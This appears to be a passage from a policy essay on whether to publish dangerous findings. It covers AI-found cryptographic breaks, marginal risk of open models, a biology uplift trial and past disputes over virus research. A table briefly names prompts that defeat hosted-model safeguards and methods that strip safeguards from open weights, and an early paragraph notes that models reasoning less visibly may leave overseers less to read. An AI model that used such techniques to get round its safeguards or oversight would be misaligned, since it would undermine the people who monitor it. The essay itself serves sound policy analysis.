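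Sometimes keeping a secret serves both safety and commercial advantage, and these checks then do little to show which one motivates a company. Anthropic told its employees that they could share information with visiting staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, except in some categories that included model architectures. Its reason, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, was a high risk of leaks. A leaked architecture could speed up a careless developer as well as a commercial rival, so the reason fits either motive.

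OpenAI fired three safety researchers around the start of October after suspecting them of leaking information about its model designs to an outside safety researcher. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information and that it had not punished them for raising concerns. The researchers denied leaking secrets and said they had warned inside the company that new designs might make AI systems harder to understand or control. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* describes one such change, which lets a model do more of its thinking before writing down each part of its reasoning. Safety researchers need to know about this change because it may leave less for human overseers to read, but competitors would also like to know about it because it may make the model more capable.

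Outsiders are unlikely to discover a company's motives in such a case, so it matters more who decides. On 25 October, AGMAI had advised companies not to choose in advance who receives results first, because this leads to unequal access, biased selection and borrowed reputation. It recommended putting results in scientific repositories that the company does not control. On 26 October, OpenAI announced the five physicists it had chosen.

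## Does publication help defenders more than attackers?

A company or independent body deciding what to publish has to judge who will gain from it. People who favour openness expect publishing a dangerous finding to help defenders more than attackers, because nobody can prepare for a threat they have not heard of. People who favour withholding think this is false for some findings. Both can be right, since the balance varies from field to field. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what the balance depends on.

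### When knowledge favours attackers

Scholars of war use the term "offence-defence balance" for how easy it is to attack compared with defending. Shevlane and Dafoe apply it to knowledge, comparing how much a published finding helps attackers and defenders. They consider only deliberate misuse and leave out the other benefits of publishing, such as faster research, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing.

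Publication gives attackers little if they would have discovered the knowledge or learned it from one another anyway, or if they cannot use it, perhaps because they lack the skill or equipment. The attackers who gain most can apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone". The number of attackers in it depends on the knowledge. If only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, nearly every competent attacker gains from reading about it. If the publication includes a program that does all the work, people with almost no skill gain too. An AI paper may help several groups at once, since the idea is useful to experts, the code to less skilled people, and the trained weights to anyone who could not afford the training.

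Publication helps defenders if they did not already know about the threat and if it brings in more people to work on a solution. But a solution must also exist and reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can fix a flaw for every visitor by changing the site's code. Locks are harder to fix. In 2003 the computer scientist Matt Blaze published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and wrote that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. In other cases, such as centrifuge blueprints for enriching uranium and the design of bunkers, the attack and the defence have so little in common that publishing details of the attack does little to help defenders.

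Invented numbers can illustrate how these conditions combine. Suppose four groups can carry out an attack and 20 percent of targets are protected. A rough measure of the danger is the number of attackers multiplied by the unprotected share of targets, here 4 × 0.8 = 3.2. Publication then enables six more groups to carry out the attack, but it also leads people to protect themselves.

| | Capable attackers | Targets with protection | Danger |
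|---|---|---|---|
| Before publication | 4 | 20% | 3.2 |
| Just after publication | 10 | 20% | 8.0 |
| Later, if half the targets gain protection | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Later, if most targets gain protection | 10 | 70% | 3.0 |

Publication makes matters much worse at first and reduces the danger only if protection eventually passes 68 percent. If nine groups already knew the attack, the danger would have started at 7.2, and even 50 percent protection would be an improvement. The measure is crude because it treats all attackers and all targets as alike, but it shows why people who agree about the number of attackers can still disagree about publishing.

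### Why software is a poor model for AI

Publishing software flaws usually helps defenders more than attackers. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers can also find such flaws themselves, because there are so many.

AI researchers borrowed their arguments about publication from computer security. OpenAI described its staged release of GPT-2 as an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from that field. Its critics also drew on security practice. A University of Washington team had built Grover, a model that wrote fake news, to study the threat. They published the code and later the weights, arguing that malicious people could build their own model anyway and that defenders needed to understand the attack. Aaron Gokaslan, who helped rebuild GPT-2, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security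 researchers often delay publication by only about a month, while OpenAI had delayed for several.

Shevlane and Dafoe object that AI misuse often exploits ordinary human habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The trick worked because people recognise one another by voice, and they would lose something useful if they stopped. Similarly, advising everyone to distrust what they read would lead people to distrust true reports too.

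Software that detects AI output is a partial defense at best. When Grover's makers removed the generated articles that their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect until the detector had trained on many of them. A detector for fake voices would have to monitor private calls, and it would flag some genuine ones. Shevlane and Dafoe add that the defenders are often companies such as Facebook, whose researchers might well have made the discovery themselves. These defenders would then learn less from publication than attackers would.

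They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will increase misuse in a significant fraction of cases. They took no measurements, and they wrote before AI systems became good at finding flaws in software. Much of the danger from AI now lies in computer security, where patches exist, but their argument still applies to imitated voices.

### Repair first, details later

Someone who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker in private. The maker confirms the flaw, writes a patch and agrees a publication date with the finder. Once the patch is out, the finder publishes the details so that others can check the repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere. Finders often set a deadline, because a maker who expected the flaw to stay secret could put off repairing it. This process, called coordinated disclosure, is meant to avoid the situation in the second row of the table, where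 ten groups know the attack and hardly anyone is protected.

It works only as fast as people can make repairs, and maintainers could not keep up with Mythos Preview. If the finder still publishes on schedule, the outcome may be closer to the 50 percent row than the 70 percent row.

Some governments want the same practice for AI capabilities. Ireland's *National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) statement on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model* called for developers to arrange safeguards and coordinated disclosure, and to involve national incident-response teams, before releasing potentially dangerous capabilities.

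### The attack on HAWK

HAWK is a method of making digital signatures, designed to withstand future quantum computers. Digital signatures let a computer check that a website or message is authentic. In May 2026, after 18 months of evaluation, the American standards agency NIST picked HAWK as one of nine candidates for the third round of a competition (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026).

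Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000, working with a researcher who was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. HAWK's security depends on disguising a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and the model found a symmetry in the lattice that nobody had exploited. Recovering a secret key for the smallest version of HAWK was expected to take 2^64 operations, but the attack takes 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions remained impractical to attack.

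Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, after confirming the result (The Hacker News, 2026). Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026) that doubling the key size would have restored the lost security, but HAWK's whole appeal was that it was more efficient than its rivals.

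On Shevlane and Dafoe's criteria, this was an easy case. Nobody used HAWK yet, so attackers had no target, and the designers could defend against the attack completely by withdrawing the scheme. Secrecy would probably not have lasted either. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Daan van Gent, who had worked on a possible attack, thought only one modest step was missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week. If that person worked independently, withholding the attack would have kept it secret for only a few days.

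If browsers and banks had already adopted HAWK, withdrawing it would have protected nobody until they had all replaced it. Anthropic asked how researchers should respond if a model found a weakness in a system already in use, and thought that universities, governments and industry would have to work out the answer together.

Cryptographers had a false alarm in November. Anthropic privately showed several of them a new result about lattices, which underlie the main standards for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Rumours of a disastrous break reached the press before anyone had published the result. On 29 November a link to the website of a new Cryptography Incident Review Group spread on X, where a post about it drew more than 1.9 million views. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) lists Green among the group's 21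 members, who advise on how to disclose weaknesses and notify the people affected. Anthropic published the result on 30 November, and the group found no practical threat to the standards, because the new attack needed more computation than attacks already known.

Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, noted the irony that a group formed to give calm advice had itself set off speculation. Sharing the result privately gave experts time to judge it, but also revealed that a secret existed, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense. In this case, the alarm probably did more harm than the result could have.

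Chris Peikert, a member of the group, wants AI companies to report failed attacks too. Publishing them is worthwhile because it shows designers which methods have held up and saves attackers only some wasted effort.

Defenders also need time to check whether an attack is real. The HAWK attack runs in a few hours against the smallest version, so anyone can test it. On the same day, Anthropic published an attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher, but that attack still needs far too much computation for anyone to run. The model produced the idea within a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green warned that models are much better at producing results that look real than at producing real ones. A company that published every apparent break immediately would therefore leave defenders to sort the real ones from the false.

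### The RSA records

RSA, invented in 1977, is one of the most common ways to encrypt data. Its public key contains the product of two secret prime numbers, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages. Since 1991 researchers have tested its strength on a public list of challenge numbers that protect no one's data. In 2020 a French and American team factored an 829-bit number from the list, using the equivalent of 2,700 years of computing on a single processor core. The recommended minimum for keys was already 2,048 bits. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team, said in *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020) that such records are necessary for deciding how long keys should be.

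On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. He first posted only one of the two primes. Anyone could verify the result by division, but the post didn't reveal his method, and observers guessed wrongly. Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* suggested that he had used no AI and had tried primes at random.

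Lu published his method six days later. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he used a known algorithm and free software, and AI coding agents helped him adapt the software to graphics chips. The computing took about two weeks and would have cost roughly $414,000. On 19 September Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude's help, using idle chips. According to Eisele's *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (2026), this took ten days and the equivalent of about 30 years of computing on a single chip.

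*RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that Weis thought many organisations with large numbers of such chips could now break 1,024-bit keys, which some old systems still use. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on these keys even cheaper. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

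The mathematics of these attacks was already public, but the engineering that made them cheap was new. Publishing it helps people who have the chips but not the skill. The defence, a longer key, has been standard advice for years, but each owner of an old key has to replace it separately. The records give those owners a reason to act, so publishing them was probably right. However, a longer key does not protect messages that somebody copied while the old key was in use.

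In March 2026, Google tried another way of warning people. It estimated what a quantum computer would need to break the cryptography behind cryptocurrencies, but kept the attack secret and published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets outsiders verify a claim without seeing the details behind it. sysdesign-wiki's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. The proof gave defenders reason to believe the threat was real and prepare for it, while attackers learned only that it existed. The technique suits claims that can be stated in exact mathematical terms, which excludes most findings about people.

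### Marginal risk

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2, it appealed to marginal risk, the extra risk that a release creates. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and co-authors (2024) turned this idea into a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Under the test, anyone who argues that releasing a model's weights is dangerous should name the threat and describe the risk and defences that exist without the release. They should then give evidence of the marginal risk, assess how easily defenders could adapt to it, and state their assumptions. Showing that an open model can write a convincing scam email would not be enough, because people can write such emails too and spam filters catch many of them.

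Kapoor and co-authors found that most of the misuse studies they reviewed skipped some of these steps. In their own analysis of two threats, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for finding software flaws, where defenders could use the same tools, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, where good defences seemed hard to find. The first judgement was about 2024 models, and Mythos Preview shows how quickly such a judgement can go out of date.

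Shevlane and Dafoe had rejected part of this reasoning four years earlier. They thought researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do, rather than excuse a publication because it adds little to the existing literature. If ten papers each raise an attacker's chance of success by a tenth, each looks harmless beside the one before, but together they multiply the chance by about 2.6.

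The marginal test is fair for judging a single release, particularly in response to claims of danger that include no comparison. For a series of releases, a regulator or journal would do better to compare each one with what was public at a fixed date, because otherwise every release raises the baseline for the next.

### Can AI help novices in the laboratory?

People worry most about marginal risk in biology, and a controlled trial can measure it. Researchers give one group of beginners an AI system and the internet, and another group only the internet, then compare what each achieves. Most early studies tested planning on paper. In 2024, for example, OpenAI had 50 biologists and 50 students answer questions with or without GPT-4, and the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The few hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer.

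Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in a laboratory near Boston, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 participants, mostly undergraduates with almost no laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that represent the main skills needed to produce a virus, using a harmless virus as a stand-in for a dangerous one. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 77 could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some safety filters switched off, while the other 76 participants had only ordinary websites. Neither group received training in the techniques, and the staff who graded the results did not know who had used AI.

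Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, though that gap is barely small enough to be explained by chance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because a video shows how to handle the equipment.

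The result supports Shevlane and Dafoe's point that people need skill to use what they read, but it does not show how much AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned for 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish the central tasks. Because so few finished, the trial had only about a one in three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Participants also had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike a real attacker, did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over how the researchers ran it.

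A bigger problem is that the trial's models are out of date. The newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available only in its last weeks, and companies have released much stronger ones since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. People with some training might also gain more than novices, because they can tell when a model is wrong. A trial with the models of late 2026 and participants who already have laboratory experience would be much more informative about the people in the Goldilocks zone.

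### Which AI findings resemble a patchable bug

Whether publication is likely to help depends largely on who can apply a defence and how many of them have to act.

| Finding | Who can apply a defence | Like a patchable bug? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program, found by AI | Its maker, then users who update | Yes, while repairs keep pace |
| A gap in the software that screens DNA orders | A few dozen companies | Yes |
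| A prompt that defeats the safeguards of a hosted model | The developer, for all users at once | Mostly, though variants may still work |
| A cheaper attack on old encryption keys | Every owner of an old key | Partly |
| A way to strip the safeguards from open weights | Nobody, for copies people have downloaded | No |
| A convincing imitation of a person's voice | Everyone, by changing their habits | No |
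| A cheaper way to train powerful models | Nobody, since the method is not a fault | No |

Coordinated disclosure is a good default for findings near the top, and the DNA screening team used it. It also lets the developer of a hosted model test a fix before anyone else learns the method.

It is harder to decide whether to publish methods for stripping the safeguards from open weights. A developer cannot recall copies of the weights, so publishing a method helps attackers and does almost nothing for the people already exposed. But other developers need to know that the safeguards can fail before they release their own weights. They need this knowledge, and perhaps a demonstration, much more than they need working code. A researcher could publish the result and offer the code through managed access to people who are building sturdier safeguards.

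A warning about voice imitation can be useful without explaining how the model works. Banks can stop accepting a voice as proof of identity, and families can agree on a password. The technical details help people build detectors, but Grover's example suggests that a freely available detector also helps attackers, who can use it to choose fakes that it misses.

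## What biology learned from its disputes over publication

A researcher who warns the public about imitated voices but withholds the model is trying to share a finding without its risky part. Biologists have argued for decades about whether this is possible and who should decide what to withhold. Several of their disputes concerned viruses that might have killed millions of people.

### Asilomar, 1975

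In 1974 a group of American biologists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University asked colleagues everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They feared that an altered microbe might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions where the estimated risk was higher, and to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments.

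The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines along these lines in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen. The guidelines have lasted half a century, but in August 2026 NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards.

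The participants at Asilomar, which biologists often cite as proof that scientists can govern themselves, had an easier task than their successors. They worried about accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda, so they could discuss every detail openly. They also stopped the experiments before anyone had a dangerous result, so nobody had to decide whether to publish one.

### Mousepox and the Fink report

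In 2001 Ron Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and their colleagues in Canberra reported that they had accidentally made mousepox so much deadlier that it killed many vaccinated mice. They had been looking for a way to control mice by making them infertile. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers feared that somebody might apply the finding to smallpox.

The researchers had consulted Australian defence officials and then published in the *Journal of Virology*, arguing that scientists and governments needed to know about the danger. Critics replied that the paper had also told terrorists about it. Deleting a few details would not have solved the problem, because the general result was the dangerous part, which Bostrom would call an idea hazard.

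Later that year, somebody mailed anthrax spores to American politicians and journalists. In 2003 the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and other leading journals announced that they would sometimes change or reject a paper whose likely harm outweighed its benefits. The US Congress meanwhile asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, how to handle dual-use research. Scientists were keen to propose rules before the government imposed its own, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a 2012 *Nature* feature republished by *Scientific American*.

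The geneticist Gerald Fink chaired the Academies' panel, and its 2004 report became known as the Fink report. It listed seven kinds of experiment that deserve close scrutiny: those that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a microbe resistant to useful drugs, make it more harmful, help it spread, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make it easier to use as a weapon. The panel also called for a national advisory board. In 2005 the government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity and had NIH manage it.

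In 2007 the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended that scientists watch for risks in their own and their colleagues' projects from the start. It also asked for ways to communicate sensitive results, including restricted publication. Scientists resisted the extra procedures. According to *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?*, the board was still waiting for an official response in late 2011.

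### The 1918 influenza and horsepox papers

The board's first two cases, in 2005, were papers about reviving the 1918 influenza virus, which killed millions of people. The board recommended publishing both in full, and the journals did. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who later chaired the board, told Scientific American that he wished it had had more time, because the papers raised many of the same issues as the later dispute over bird flu. He regretted the decision's effect on policy, since the board had recommended publishing work on reviving a pandemic virus without setting any limit.

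Many scientists think horsepox, another relative of smallpox, is extinct in nature. In January 2018 a team led by David Evans at the University of Alberta reported in *PLOS ONE* that it had synthesised the virus. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. The journal's committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks.

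Critics said the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980, and that the world already had good vaccines against it. Evans's defenders answered that scientists had synthesised poliovirus in 2002, so informed people already knew such work was possible. Both arguments concern marginal risk. The defenders were right that the idea was already known, but the paper also supplied some of the details. Evans had described the work to a WHO committee in 2016, and the press had reported it in 2017, so the journal's committee could keep only the details secret when it considered the paper.

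### The advice to redact the H5N1 papers

By early 2012 the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed 59 percent of the people known to have caught it. It rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but health officials feared it might evolve to do so. In 2006 an NIH panel made research on this possibility a priority. NIH then paid for work by Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and by Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the universities of Wisconsin–Madison and Tokyo. Robert Webster, a virologist on the panel, recalled that the panel considered laboratory safety carefully but that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface".

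Both teams produced viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he called the virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". The teams had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*, and the US government asked the board for advice.

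On 12 October eight members received the papers by courier, with instructions to destroy them after the review. The whole board soon joined in, exchanging hundreds of emails and spending more than 24 hours on conference calls. On 21 November they advised the journals to publish the main conclusions but give the methods and data only to approved scientists and health officials. It was the first time the board had recommended any restriction.

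The members, who were unanimous, explained their reasons in *Science* in January, in a statement reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They thought governments needed to know that the virus could adapt to mammals so that they could prepare. But they also thought the details might help a person, organisation or government make a similar virus, and that the possible harm was unusually large. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist, at first thought redaction was a slippery slope, but changed his mind because the work seemed too easy to repeat.

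The advice had no legal force. The US health department accepted it and passed it on in December. The department added that the government was working on a secure way to give the details to people with a legitimate need. On 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause in research that would make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals.

### The WHO meeting and the reversed vote

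The WHO brought 22 people to Geneva on 16 and 17 February, including both lead researchers, the journals' editors, Keim and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full papers and the redacted versions under tight security. The group preferred to publish the papers in full, although CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Keim and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the research, did not support this. The group also wanted the pause to continue while experts reviewed laboratory safety.

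The WHO participants thought the findings would help health officials spot dangerous changes in wild viruses and might help with vaccines. Some also doubted that redaction would keep the details secret, because the methods were familiar and knowledgeable scientists could work out what was missing. Casadevall had used nearly the same fact to argue for withholding the details. Redaction would still have hindered less skilled people, but the participants did not say how many such people there were.

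At the US government's request, the board met again on 29 and 30 March to consider revised papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's in full and a vote of 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some clarifications. The majority had concluded that the viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, so the papers would not immediately help anyone cause harm. They were also more convinced that the findings would help with monitoring wild viruses, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. They still wanted Fouchier's paper to leave out any further information that could help someone make a virus with both properties.

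The six dissenters read the same paper and concluded that Fouchier's virus seemed as harmful as its parent. They also doubted that health officials would benefit soon, because wild viruses might change in other ways and existing surveillance was too slow to catch a highly transmissible flu before it spread.

The reversal is weak evidence that the original advice was wrong, because both the evidence and the members' options had changed. By March they could vote only to publish a paper in full or to block it. Ken Berns, a member of the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that "they couldn't make redaction work" because no good international mechanism existed and no agency would take one on. Keim and several others still said that controlled access to some of the data would have been best.

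Some board members also complained about the process. David Relman, who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, said he had too little time to assess new data. Michael Osterholm wrote in a leaked letter that the presentations had favoured publication, a claim the board's director at NIH disputed. NIH had funded both the flu research and the work of some board members. Michael Imperiale, a member who favoured publication, admitted that the thought of offending NIH had crossed his mind, but said he had followed his conscience. Fauci called the idea that NIH would take revenge "preposterous".

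Akst reports in *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov't* that NIH director Francis Collins announced on 20 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the new advice. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

### Why nobody could share the redacted details

In 2007 the board had asked for ways to restrict publication, but nobody had set any up, so officials had to invent one in a few weeks. They needed to decide who could apply for the details, who would judge the applications, how to send the details securely and who would be liable for a leak. Flu laboratories in many countries had a claim to the details, and the WHO participants saw no way to share them with all of those laboratories and still keep them confidential.

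Collins told the board in March that foreign freedom-of-information laws and export-control rules made it impossible to set up selective sharing quickly. Redaction could also have disrupted the agreement on sharing flu viruses that WHO members had reached in 2011 after Indonesia's protest. Fouchier's team had worked with a virus from Indonesia and Kawaoka's with one from Vietnam. To officials in such countries, redaction looked like rich countries keeping findings about their viruses from them.

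Everyone at the WHO meeting agreed that no system could be ready in time, but they thought one might be useful later. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said it was very important to have one before the next dispute. The board repeated the request in March, and even the six dissenters supported it. The IBBIS scheme for the DNA-screening paper, which opened in 2025, showed that biologists could answer most of the WHO's questions when they had well over a year and no treaty or outbreak depended on the answer.

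### The Dutch export licence and the end of the pause

The Dutch government treated publishing Fouchier's paper abroad like exporting sensitive goods and required him to get an export licence. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the American dispute took the government by surprise, and it saw a licence as the only instrument available. Fouchier applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 for publishing without one, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

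Erasmus Medical Center challenged the licence requirement in court. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeal court annulled that ruling in summer 2015 because the centre already had its licence and so had no case. Dutch officials thought the outcome vindicated them, while van der Bruggen still found the legal basis unclear. The Dutch academy of sciences had recommended a small permanent advisory board in 2013 and had received no official reply by August 2015.

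The researchers' 60-day pause lasted a year. They ended it in January 2013, before the United States had finished its rules for funding such work, because they did not know how long that would take. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013) quoted Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, who called the decision "premature and irresponsible". He said that nobody had independently assessed the risks and benefits, and that the WHO and NIH had not held the broad, Asilomar-style discussion they had promised. Osterholm, who thought the research should continue, said the pause had not settled how to share the details safely.

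The pause gave scientists time to explain their precautions and governments time to start writing rules, but it did not bring agreement. In *H5N1* (2014), Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had served on the board, found that there was still no consensus about oversight.

### Publishing the danger of mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against building mirror life, meaning organisms made from mirror images of the molecules in natural ones. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which might then spread through people, animals and plants. Nobody could build such bacteria yet, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They asked researchers not to try, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe. Some of them had worked towards mirror life.

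One objection to the warning is that it is an attention hazard, because few people had heard of mirror life before the paper appeared and anyone looking for a weapon now knows what worries the experts. The argument for publishing is that scientists were already discussing mirror life openly and saw it as an interesting goal. The person most likely to build it was a curious researcher with a grant, and the authors could hardly persuade every such researcher and funder in private.

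The warning was also easier to justify because nobody would be able to build mirror bacteria for a long time. An attacker who read it in 2024 could do nothing with it, whereas a funder could change its plans at once. In July 2026 the US government barred federal funding for creating mirror organisms. The objection to publishing the warning will become stronger as the technology improves, because the warning will still be available when mirror bacteria are easier to build.

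### American rules up to 2026

The US government released its first general policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, while the board was reconsidering the H5N1 papers. Agencies had to review research they funded if it used any of 15 dangerous microbes or toxins and could have any of seven effects similar to those in the Fink report. Epstein (2025) pointed out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the policy would have covered the H5N1 work if it had existed when the scientists first proposed that work.

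In 2013 the health department added stricter conditions for H5N1 research like Fouchier's. One, which Epstein considers the most important, was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. If a virus would almost never arise in nature, studying it does not help anyone prepare for an outbreak, and the main way it could cause one is by escaping from a laboratory.

The dispute revived in 2014, after staff at government laboratories shipped live anthrax by mistake and found forgotten vials of smallpox virus. One group of scientists called for a halt to creating potential pandemic viruses until somebody had measured the risks and benefits. Another group, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such research was essential, could be done safely, and often had results that nobody could assess in advance. That October the government paused funding for some work on influenza, SARS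 and MERS. It replaced the pause with a review process in 2017, and merged its rules in a 2024 policy that, according to Epstein, dropped the condition about natural evolution.

President Trump ordered a new policy in May 2025 and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which gives a microbe new and more harmful properties. The United States Government (2026) issued the policy on 20 July 2026. It replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. Most of these outcomes resemble the Fink report's categories, but they also include recreating an extinct or eradicated microbe. The government counts information hazards as a possible form of this harm.

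If a project only might lead to such an outcome, an independent board must review it before an agency funds it. The board should normally answer within 90 days, and its members must be named and have no conflicts of interest. A scientist who unexpectedly gets a prohibited result must stop and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The government gave agencies until 17 November to issue guidance to institutions, and institutions until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

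The ban does not cover privately funded work, although institutions that take federal money must report it. Purely computational research is also allowed unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern. The policy leaves journals to decide how to review risky papers and does not create the system for sharing restricted details that the board requested in 2012.

In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, who supports the ban, welcomed its coverage of bird flu, the 1918 virus and mirror organisms. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the ban's broad categories could stop research the country needs for future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*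 (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules feared the vague wording would cause confusion. Biosecurity experts cautiously praised the government's new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*.

### Reviewing the experiment before the paper

Biologists commonly conclude from these disputes that review should come before an experiment, because several people already know the result by the time a paper reaches a journal. Some of the disputes support this conclusion more strongly than others.

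| Case | When people first weighed the danger | Could an editor cut out the risky part? |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (Asilomar) | Before the experiments | The question did not arise |
| Mousepox | After the result | No, the general result was the danger |
| 1918 influenza | With the papers ready to publish | Nobody tried |
| H5N1 | After Fouchier had announced his result | Partly, but nobody could share the rest |
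| Horsepox | After the result | Only the details, since the press had reported the rest |
| Mirror life | At least a decade before anyone could do it | No, the warning had to name the danger |

The H5N1 case gives the strongest support for reviewing research in advance. NIH knew what research it was funding, so an advance review could have settled how to communicate the results before Fouchier presented them in Malta. The review might not have stopped the work, because an NIH panel had asked for research of this kind and another panel might also have judged it worth doing.

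The mousepox experiment is a counterexample, because its result surprised the researchers and reviewers of the proposal probably wouldn't have foreseen it either. The 2026 stop-and-report rule is better suited to such surprises, but it depends on the scientist recognising the danger and admitting it.

Mistakes in advance review are also harder to correct than mistakes in review at publication, because a journal can later publish a paper it wrongly held back, but an experiment that nobody runs produces nothing to release. The rules therefore need to be precise about what they forbid, and critics of the 2026 policy have a good point about its wording.

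### Redaction and where the details go

The H5N1 dispute shows that redaction fails without a working way to share the redacted material with vetted scientists. The board's advice would have given governments the warning while slowing down less skilled attackers, but it collapsed largely because no such system existed.

A channel would not have helped in every case. With mousepox and mirror life, any useful warning has to include the dangerous information, which fits into a sentence. Redaction is useful when people can understand and act on a danger without the details, and the details take real skill to reconstruct. H5N1 met the first condition for governments making general preparations, but not for laboratories that wanted to look for particular changes in wild viruses, so the channel had to reach those laboratories.

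### National decisions about a global risk

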